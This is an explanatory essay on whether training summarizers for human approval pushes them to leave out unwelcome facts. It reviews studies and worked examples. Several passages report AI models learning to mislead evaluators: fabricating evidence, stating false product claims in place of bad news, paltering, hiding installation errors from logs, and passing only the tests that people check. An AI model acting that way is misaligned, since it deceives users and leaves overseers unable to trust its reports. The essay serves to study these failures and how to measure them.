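Suppose a summarizer trained for approval reads a 200-page inspection report that contains one unwelcome fact, such as a corroded cable that will be expensive to replace. It can report the fact, misstate it or leave it out. In this invented example, the summarizer loses 1 point of approval for reporting the fact, because the grader dislikes the news, and 10 points for any error the grader catches. The grader checks 5 of the summary's 10 claims and reads 10 pages of the report.

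| What the summary does | Chance that the grader catches an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fact | None | 1 |
| Misstates the fact | 5/10 = 50% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Omits the fact | At most 10/200 = 5% | At most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |

Omission is the choice that loses the least approval. The 5% is an upper limit because a grader who happens to read the right page must also notice that the summary omits the cable.

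More generally, a summarizer loses less approval on average by omitting a fact than by reporting it if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is less than the loss from reporting. With these numbers, the two losses are equal when the grader catches 10% of omissions, which would require reading at least 20 pages. If the source were a single page that the grader read carefully, the chance of being caught could be close to 100%, and the summarizer would lose much less by reporting the fact.

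The argument predicts that summarizers will omit unwelcome facts, rather than write shorter summaries in general. Reporting a welcome fact gains approval, so training doesn't encourage leaving it out. The summarizer needn't intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever scored well. This differs from the earlier case, where deleting a doubtful claim can raise a faithfulness score, because here the summarizer could have stated the fact correctly.

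The illustration describes real training only if graders check a summary's claims more thoroughly than they read its source, some true facts lower approval when the summary includes them, and training responds to the resulting difference in reward.

### Do graders overlook missing content?

Graders miss gaps in summaries even when they have the source. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. The graders had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as necessary. Some also saw eight critiques written by a language model.

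| Model-written summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Share in which graders found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, and reports of this type of flaw also increased the most when graders had help. In one example, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that it was in the video game Minecraft. Graders working alone had apparently given good ratings to many summaries without noticing what was missing. Training a summarizer on those ratings would have done little to discourage such omissions.

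Many of the extra flaws were minor, and graders could have accepted wrong critiques. To check, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Graders found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with critiques. The summary writers judged a similar share of the graders' criticisms valid in both conditions (73% and 71%), so the critiques don't seem to have made graders much less careful.

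None of this shows that people miss omissions more often than false statements. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients caught the two about equally often. The gap in the illustration, 50% against 5%, is therefore an assumption about long sources.

People also miss many false statements. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers look for errors in model outputs, including news summaries, and compared the results with their own careful annotations. The crowd workers underestimated how often the outputs contained factual errors or misrepresented the source, especially when the text sounded confident.

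In the same study, other workers gave each output an overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. Missing content wasn't among the ten types of error the study tested, so it can't show how much an omission lowers the score.

Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, so training for approval could push a summarizer to drop qualifiers and write "the bridge is safe" instead of "the bridge is safe for pedestrians until April". But saying less didn't always improve ratings. When the researchers told models to sound cautious and uncertain, the outputs tended to be shorter and contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' own count, yet they received the worst ratings.

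### Does training exploit what graders don't check?

There is good evidence that training for approval can push a summarizer towards leaving things out. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged the outputs under a time limit. Those judging answers had three minutes and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

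The team tried two rewards for question answering, one from ratings of answers to this kind of question and the other from general preferences between chatbot responses.

| Task | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
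| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. For the questions, people had to choose between two answers, and after the model was trained they caught fewer wrong answers than they would have by tossing a coin.

The programming result is the closest to the argument about omissions. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass every test the human evaluators wrote, even when they failed more of the full test set than the untrained model's programs did. The model had improved on what people checked, and a summarizer could similarly learn to get its stated claims right while leaving out material from the parts of the source that nobody reads.

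However, the question-answering models learned to fabricate evidence as well as to defend wrong answers with selected quotations from the passage. After training, people caught only 30% to 35% of the wrong answers. At that rate, a misstatement in the illustration would have an expected penalty of 3 to 3.5 instead of 5. The expected penalty for an omission would still be lower, at 0.5, but the models in the study couldn't choose omission because they always had to pick an answer and argue for it.

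### Unwelcome facts and false claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how AI assistants handle unwelcome facts when helping people choose products. The shopper wants a particular feature but sees only the prices, while the assistant may also have the product details. The table shows what Llama 3 8B told shoppers about the cheapest product, before and after training for user satisfaction, when the product details given to the model showed that the feature was missing.

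| What the assistant claimed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product lacks the feature (true) | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| Uncertain | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| The product has the feature (false) | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the assistant much less likely to report bad news, which suggests that reporting it lowered approval. But the assistant mostly replaced the truth with a false claim. It also became less likely to give uncertain answers, the category closest to withholding the fact.

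This fits the illustration if the chances of being caught are different. The shopper had asked about the feature, so they would have noticed if the reply left it out. But they couldn't see the product details, so they couldn't catch a false claim until after the rating. If a grader never catches misstatements, they carry no penalty and may even gain approval by giving the reader good news.

Liang and colleagues also measured *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a misleading impression. An example is telling an investor that a fund has historically had strong returns without mentioning its high risks. In the shopping experiment, training increased paltering by 57.8% and unsupported claims by 55.6%, so it didn't clearly increase one more than the other. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were only 7.9% and 9.4%.

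Paltering did become more harmful, however. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value shoppers got from their purchases. The estimated loss from paltering nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed about the same (from 0.58 to 0.53). A language model labelled the responses, and people often disagreed with each other about the labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

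AgentDecept, the study of agents reporting on their own work, also found far more false claims than concealment, but it tested models under pressure and did not measure the effects of training.

Delaying the rating could reduce the incentive to mislead. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the assistant's advice before they gave feedback. Models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. For a summarizer, this might mean waiting to rate the summary until the bridge's owner has acted on it and learned what the full report contained.

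### Raters often prefer fuller summaries

The main counterargument is that people tend to like longer answers. According to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the responses people chose in preference data were generally longer than those they rejected. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that in tasks such as summarization, raters typically prefer thorough explanations to brief, vague ones.

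The preference for longer responses has a strong effect on training. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that RLHF raised the reward largely by making responses longer. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over models trained only on examples. If training pushes this hard towards longer text, a summarizer has room for facts it would otherwise have cut.

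Stiennon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about summaries. Labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary included) and overall quality. The models trained on human feedback scored higher than those trained only on example summaries on all four, especially coverage.

In one post, the writer asks for advice about a date at the beach. The summary from the model trained on examples mentions the date, the beach, the request for advice and that the couple met a few days earlier. The summary from the model trained on feedback leaves out when they met, but adds that this is the writer's first date, that it is tomorrow, that they are cycling there and that the writer is nervous and excited.

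Differences in length accounted for only about a third of the gap between the two kinds of model in how often people preferred their summaries to human-written ones. After adjustment for length, people still preferred the largest feedback-trained model's summaries about 65% of the time. However, the reward model's scores were too biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

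The gain in coverage may depend on raters being able to judge the whole source, and these raters had good conditions for catching omissions. Each time, they compared summaries of one short post, and the researchers asked them how well a summary would convey that post to someone who couldn't read it. The researchers also trained the raters, answered their questions and monitored their work. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons.

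Comparing two summaries also helps raters notice omissions. If one mentions the corroded cable and the other doesn't, the rater can see the difference without opening the report. Comparison doesn't help if both summaries omit the cable, and training could reward the omission if the rater prefers the summary without the bad news.

Stiennon and colleagues didn't vary how much of the source raters could see, so their results can't show whether coverage would still improve if the source were a 200-page report. They say future work should address tasks in which people can't easily judge the output.

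A preference for longer summaries also does little to prevent selective omission. A long summary can cover most of the source and still leave out the one fact that its reader wouldn't like. Developers also have reasons to remove this preference. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out that longer responses are more likely to contain inaccuracies, which raters may miss, and that some benchmarks now penalize length. A summarizer trained with a length penalty or a strict word limit would again have to choose which facts to drop.

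### When silence looks suspicious

Whether leaving something out raises a summary's rating also depends on what graders assume when the summary doesn't mention it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. A buyer who knows this will assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, so any seller whose goods are better than the worst gains by disclosing their quality.

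This reasoning works only if the buyer knows that the seller has something to disclose. Someone who reads only the summary of the footbridge report doesn't know whether the engineer found corrosion, so they have no reason to be suspicious when the summary doesn't mention it. If every summary had to include a line on the condition of the cables, readers would notice if that line were blank.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows mathematically how a similar effect arises in training. In its example, an AI agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so if a program doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have hidden a failed installation or never attempted one. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, training rewards the agent for hiding errors, but if the user is suspicious enough, training no longer rewards hiding them. In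 a small simulation, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the user suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, training can reward the agent for writing a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

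"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that, under certain assumptions, if raters see only part of what a model does and training rewards something other than the best behaviour, the model will appear to do better than it did, waste effort on looking good, or both. Raters who see only part of a source could therefore push a summarizer towards omission or padding, depending on what they assume when a summary doesn't mention something.

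### Training on automatic scores

Automatic metrics can also serve as the reward. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model to reward one-sentence news summaries that were supported by the source article. They also penalized the model for drifting from the original summarizer, because they expected that the reward alone could make the summaries less informative.

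With a weak penalty, the entailment model accepted 95% of summaries, up from 64%, and average length fell from 21.7 tokens to 17.7. With a stronger penalty, it accepted 83%, and length fell only to 20.1. A much smaller model fared worse under the stronger penalty and learned to write summaries about half as long as the references.

Roit and colleagues inspected 60 summaries for which the entailment model's verdict had changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summarizer had dropped a detail, such as a time or a place. One summary originally said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and the later version left out the reason for the arrest. In 13 others, the summarizer had replaced something specific with a broader description. The researchers conclude that the summarizer learned to mention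 fewer details to avoid inconsistencies.

But human raters preferred the results. With the weak penalty, they approved 78.0% of summaries for salience, up from 61.6%, and considered 56.6% supported by the article, up from 27.3%. One likely reason is that many of the lost details were false, since the summarizer had learned from reference summaries that often contained information missing from the article. Removing an invented detail isn't an omission, and the count of 27 doesn't separate invented details from true ones. A yes-or-no rating of a single sentence is also a rough test of coverage.

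The same paper compares this reward with the human-feedback approach on Reddit posts:

| How the model was trained | Summaries accepted by the entailment model | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 94.1% | 27.7 |
| Examples, then entailment reward | 99.4% | 26.6 |
| Examples, then human preferences | 94.6% | 37.1 |

Training on human preferences made summaries longer, while training on the faithfulness reward made them slightly shorter. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the model trained on human preferences came from a different research team.

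Adding completeness to the reward doesn't guarantee fuller summaries. SummLLaMA is a summarizer trained on language-model feedback about faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) compares it with an ordinary Llama model of the same size, using FineSurE's scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Instruction to the model | Llama completeness | SummLLaMA completeness | Llama conciseness | SummLLaMA conciseness |
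|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize completeness | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Balance the two | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Prioritize conciseness | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

SummLLaMA was much more concise but less complete under all three instructions, even the one to prioritize completeness. Completeness and conciseness conflict most among good summaries. When one of the two scores was at least 0.5, they were almost uncorrelated (−0.04 on average), but when one was at least 0.9, the correlation was −0.85. A combined score can therefore improve while completeness gets worse.

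Liu and colleagues developed a training method that lets the user choose whether to prioritise completeness or conciseness. It ranks several summaries of the same source by their scores on both, and trains the model to give higher-ranked summaries a higher probability. An additional term rewards the model for following the user's stated priority. Their version of Llama matched SummLLaMA's overall quality when told to balance the two, and favoured completeness when told to, while remaining faithful. Five people compared pairs of its summaries that had the same number of sentences, and on average they identified the one meant to be more complete 85% of the time.

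Rewarding informativeness without also rewarding consistency can lead a summarizer to include claims the source doesn't support. *MaxIM* (2026), a method for training models to write summaries incrementally, uses both rewards. In tests on chatbot conversations, removing the consistency reward raised the rate of contradictions from 4.27% to 6.48%, because the remaining reward encouraged speculative claims.

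These results suggest that training tends to shift errors towards whatever the reward doesn't measure. They are weaker evidence about whether training leads summarizers to omit unwelcome facts, such as a corroded cable. A reward for entailment or key-fact coverage could make a summarizer leave out details that are risky to state or take up space, but it doesn't fall just because the news is bad.

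### What is shown and what is inferred

Experiments show that training on human preferences can improve how well summaries cover short posts. They also show that graders overlook gaps in summaries, and that training for approval can make a model's errors harder to catch. In experiments, rewarding faithfulness alone can also shorten summaries and remove details, and training for user satisfaction can make an assistant less likely to report bad news.

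It is an inference that these effects would combine in a summarizer of long documents and lead it to omit unwelcome facts instead of misstating them. None of these experiments trained a summarizer on ratings from people who had read only part of a long source and then compared how often it kept welcome and unwelcome facts. The shopping results are a reason for caution about predicting omission instead of misstatement, because the assistant in that experiment mostly replaced bad news with false claims.

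## Why are selective omissions harder to score than accidental ones?

In a single summary, a selective omission looks just like an accidental one. Omissions are selective if a summarizer leaves out facts of one kind, such as unwelcome ones, more often than comparable facts of another kind. To find that pattern, an evaluator has to check many summaries against a list of facts sorted by kind.

Suppose a report has 40 key facts, four of them unwelcome to the reader or awkward for the author. A summary that leaves out one fact scores 39/40, whichever fact it is. A summarizer that drops facts at random will omit one of those four 10% of the time, so a single case doesn't show that the omission was selective.

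Three unwelcome omissions in a row would be much more suspicious than one. If a tenth of the facts in each of three reports are unwelcome, and a summarizer leaves out one fact from each report at random, the probability that all three omitted facts are unwelcome is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But this probability applies only to a summarizer chosen in advance. Someone who checked 1,000 unbiased summarizers would expect about one of them to leave out three unwelcome facts.

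Average completeness can hide the pattern however many summaries there are:

| | Unwelcome facts kept | Other facts kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer A | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Summarizer B | 50% | 95% | 90.5% |

B is ten times as likely to drop an unwelcome fact as any other, but only 4 of the 40 facts are unwelcome, so its average omission rate is the same as A's. Only the gap between the first two columns, which is 45 percentage points for B and zero for A, shows the difference.

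### What hides the pattern

Faithfulness scores can't detect omissions, and averaging makes a single missing fact hard to see in a completeness score. Flagging each missing critical fact, as Fox and colleagues did, avoids the averaging. But a flag on one missing fact doesn't show whether facts of that kind are omitted more often than others.

People probably also disagree more about a fact's importance when it is unwelcome, since someone has a reason to play it down. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had language models summarize Swiss court decisions from the viewpoint of different legal roles. Three people with Swiss legal training then judged whether each summary favoured a particular side. Their agreement was 0.47 for criminal cases and 0.28 for private disputes, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement.

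Automatic sorting had similar problems. For summaries of private disputes written without a role, the labels from two language models implied slight tilts in opposite directions, one towards the plaintiff (0.032) and one against (−0.040). Invented facts are easier to sort. On the benchmark of made-up decisions in *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), a model that saw one unlabelled fact at a time recovered the intended label 95% of the time.

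An omission can also be hard to detect when a summary mentions the fact in passing. Both detection methods that Fox and colleagues proposed failed on facts restated elsewhere in a medical note, and a softened mention can count as full coverage. In one *JANUS* scenario, a family is choosing a health plan that makes them pay up to $8,900 a year themselves and doesn't cover out-of-network care except in listed emergencies. A summary meant to increase enrolment describes the cost as "just $8,900" and the out-of-network restriction as an "emergency safety net". A key-fact check would find both facts even though the summary plays them down.

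Finally, a model that writes the list of key facts may overlook the same facts as the summarizer, and those omissions would then not be counted. This is a conjecture. The best evidence against it is that the model in Fox and colleagues' study recovered almost every fact that people had recorded for invented consultations, but nobody had sorted those facts into welcome and unwelcome ones. *JANUS* provides weak evidence for it. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers had to amend 6.7% of the unfavourable ones but only 1.7% of the favourable ones. The model may be worse at thinking of drawbacks, or good drawbacks may simply be harder to write.

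### Designs that could measure selectivity

The first requirement is to finalize and sort the list of facts before anyone sees the summary. Otherwise, a grader may judge a fact important because it is missing, or excuse its absence because the summary reads well without it.

In a preliminary test by Cho and colleagues, a language model compared each summary with a neutral one from a law blog and gave it a bias score from 0 to 10 based on missing points. The score probably measured incompleteness more than one-sidedness, because the instructions asked for missing points whichever side they helped. Summaries written for an impartial judge averaged about 6.5, and those for a defence lawyer about 7.0. For their stricter main analysis, the researchers had a model list the facts in each court decision, label them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, then check which ones each summary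 included.

A stronger design uses matched pairs of facts planted in the same source. For example, researchers could add to the footbridge report that the cable repair will cost £50,000 more than planned and that the repainting will cost £50,000 less. The two facts should be about equal in length, certainty and prominence, and half of the reports should present them in the opposite order. They also need to matter equally to the reader. A failed safety test is usually more important than a passed one, so even a summarizer that dropped both equally often would serve the reader badly.

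A report gives evidence of a preference only when its summary keeps one of the two facts and drops the other. Suppose this happens in 20 of 100 reports, and the dropped fact is the unwelcome one in 15 of them. A summarizer with no preference would drop the unwelcome fact in 15 or more of those 20 reports about 2% of the time. If a summarizer rarely drops anything, few reports will provide this evidence, so the test would need many more reports.

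A measure of selective omission has to keep the direction of each imbalance when it averages across summaries. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures that differ in this respect. *Equal Coverage* averages the size of each summary's imbalance between groups of documents, such as positive and negative reviews. *Coverage Parity* averages the imbalances with their signs, so opposite leanings cancel out. If half of a system's summaries lean towards positive reviews and half lean equally towards negative ones, the system does badly on the first measure and well on the second. A system that always leans the same way does badly on both.

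### Qualifiers lost from summaries of research

The clearest one-way pattern in existing data involves limits on scientific claims. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their sources and counted changes in both directions. A summary could broaden a restricted conclusion, for instance by dropping the share of patients it applied to, or narrow a broad one. The table covers 100 medical abstracts, of which 80 had only restricted conclusions and 20 had a broad one.

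| Model | Restricted conclusions broadened | Broad conclusions narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o broadened conclusions at a much higher rate than they narrowed them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both at about the same rate. The raw counts overstate the tendency to broaden, because four times as many abstracts could be broadened as narrowed.

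Shortening a text doesn't have to cause this. When experts summarized 100 medical articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*, their summaries didn't contain broad conclusions significantly more often than the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by the GPT-4 versions and DeepSeek, taken together. But the experts were writing for other specialists, and journalists or press officers might have done worse.

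Asking for accuracy seemed to backfire. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that human raters may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers during training. Randomness in the models' choice of words matters too, since the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the researchers removed it. They didn't test whether anyone would find the lost qualifiers unwelcome, and the models probably dropped some because the sentences were simpler without them.

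### Unequal coverage of opinions

Studies of reviews and debates come closer to sorting content by kind, but their results are mixed. Li and colleagues had 13 language models summarize sets of eight Amazon reviews, and most of the models gave too much weight to negative reviews and too little to positive ones. *JANUS* aside, a habit of hiding bad news would produce the opposite result, at least from the seller's point of view. Whether a fact is unwelcome depends on the reader, though, since a shopper may be glad of the warning.

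*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found a similar tendency to tone down praise. The most common change in its Amazon summaries was from positive to neutral. This occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries by Llama and GPT-3.5 and in 21.2% of those by the small model Phi-3-mini.

The models that Li and colleagues tested also tended to favour the majority opinion. With Gemma 2 27B, both positive and negative reviews received below-average coverage when they were in the minority, but the shortfall was much larger for positive reviews (0.076) than for negative ones (0.005). The team could separate the effect of being in the minority from the effect of sentiment because it had balanced the number of mostly positive and mostly negative sets.

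Summaries also represented minority opinions less well in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which tested 18 models. For two of its questions, 1,000 people gave their views and said whether they thought most Americans would disagree. A trained judge model scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 lower on one about how AI had changed their lives.

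When the researchers instead picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain these gaps. But the judge model's scores agreed only moderately with human judgments, and it might give lower scores to hesitant or unusual opinions regardless of the summary.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) evaluated five models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model reconstructed what each speaker had said using only the summary, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they left out less of what those parties had said. The analysis adjusted for when each person spoke but not for their language,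 which also affected how well the summaries represented them. The difference between parties is therefore weak evidence of a political preference.

News summaries may have a related problem. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) evaluated 27 models in *Frame In, Frame Out* and found that machine-written summaries often framed events through selective emphasis or omission more than human-written ones did. This result is harder to interpret because their measure records only whether a summary frames the story, not which side the framing favors.

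### The innocent explanation

A summarizer can omit unwelcome facts more often than others without favouring good news. Any summary is more likely to leave out facts that appear only once, in cautious wording, or in a part of the document that summarizers tend to overlook. Unwelcome facts may often be of this kind, because authors can mention a problem once, in hedged terms, near the end.

There is good evidence that where content appears in the source affects how well a summary represents it. In the parliamentary debates, every model except GPT-5 represented speakers in the middle less well than those at the start, the end or both. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small models Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce the bias. *ARC* (2025) found that summaries of long legal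 cases also drew most on the beginning and end, whereas human-written summaries of one set of cases followed no fixed pattern.

The deliberation study supports the other two parts of the explanation. It attributes the gap on tariffs to the scarcity of minority views, and notes that people who felt they were in the minority often wrote with less confidence, using phrases such as "I'm not sure".

Suppose all four unwelcome facts in the 40-fact report appear only once, in the middle, and the summarizer drops 30% of facts in that position and 5% of the others. It would then omit unwelcome facts six times as often, even if it treated good and bad news the same way. This pattern would harm the reader whatever caused it, but it wouldn't show that the summarizer was seeking approval.

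### Changing only which facts are welcome

An evaluator can separate selective omissions from accidental ones by keeping the source fixed and changing only which outcome the summary is supposed to favour. For example, one summary of a footbridge report could be for a contractor who wants the bridge to stay open and another for a campaigner who wants it closed. Each fact has the same position, wording and frequency in the source both times, so these can't explain why a fact is missing from only one summary.

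*JANUS* comes closest to this. Each of its 160 scenarios describes a decision, such as choosing a pension fund, with three facts in favour and three against in a shuffled order. Twelve model set-ups summarized every scenario twice. One prompt asked for a neutral summary, and the other gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. With 5,760 opportunities to omit each kind of fact under each prompt, the published rates correspond to these counts:

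| Facts omitted | Neutral prompt | Prompt with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the goal | 40 | 66 |
| Unfavourable to the goal | 23 | 85 |

With the neutral prompt, the models left out more favourable facts than unfavourable ones. When given a goal, they left out nearly four times as many unfavourable facts as before, but only about two-thirds more favourable ones. The innocent explanation can't account for this increase in selectivity, because the models and the facts were the same. But the effect was tiny, since even with a goal the models kept 98.5% of the unfavourable facts. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, accounted for 16 of the 62 additional omissions of unfavourable facts.

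The goal had larger effects on presentation. Summaries written with a goal described the facts in more favourable terms in all 12 set-ups, and put favourable facts significantly closer to the start in 11. Two people also compared pairs of summaries without knowing which one was written with a goal. In 56% of their judgements on the pairs that differed most under the benchmark's scoring, they said the summary with a goal gave a more favourable impression than the evidence justified, compared with 14% for the pairs that differed least.

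Cho and colleagues' study of 200 court decisions is consistent with this. In criminal cases, summaries for the defence included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, depending on which model scored them. Summaries written without a role had a gap of about 5 points, so writing for the defence didn't increase this kind of selectivity. But legal experts considered every defence summary by OpenAI's o1 favourable to the defendant, compared with fewer than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors. The experts reviewed only five criminal cases, and o1 had been prompted to argue for its client, so they were probably reacting more to the arguments than to missing facts.

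*JANUS* may understate how much selective omission occurs in summaries of longer documents. Six facts of about ten words each fit easily into a short summary, so the models had little need to drop any. With a strict word limit, a summary of a report containing 40 facts would have to leave some out, and a goal could then have more influence over which ones.

The benchmark also stated the goal in the prompt, so it shows how models follow an instruction, not what they learn from training for approval. To test the effect of training, researchers would need to give a model the same sources and neutral prompt before and after it, with unwelcome facts matched to welcome ones.
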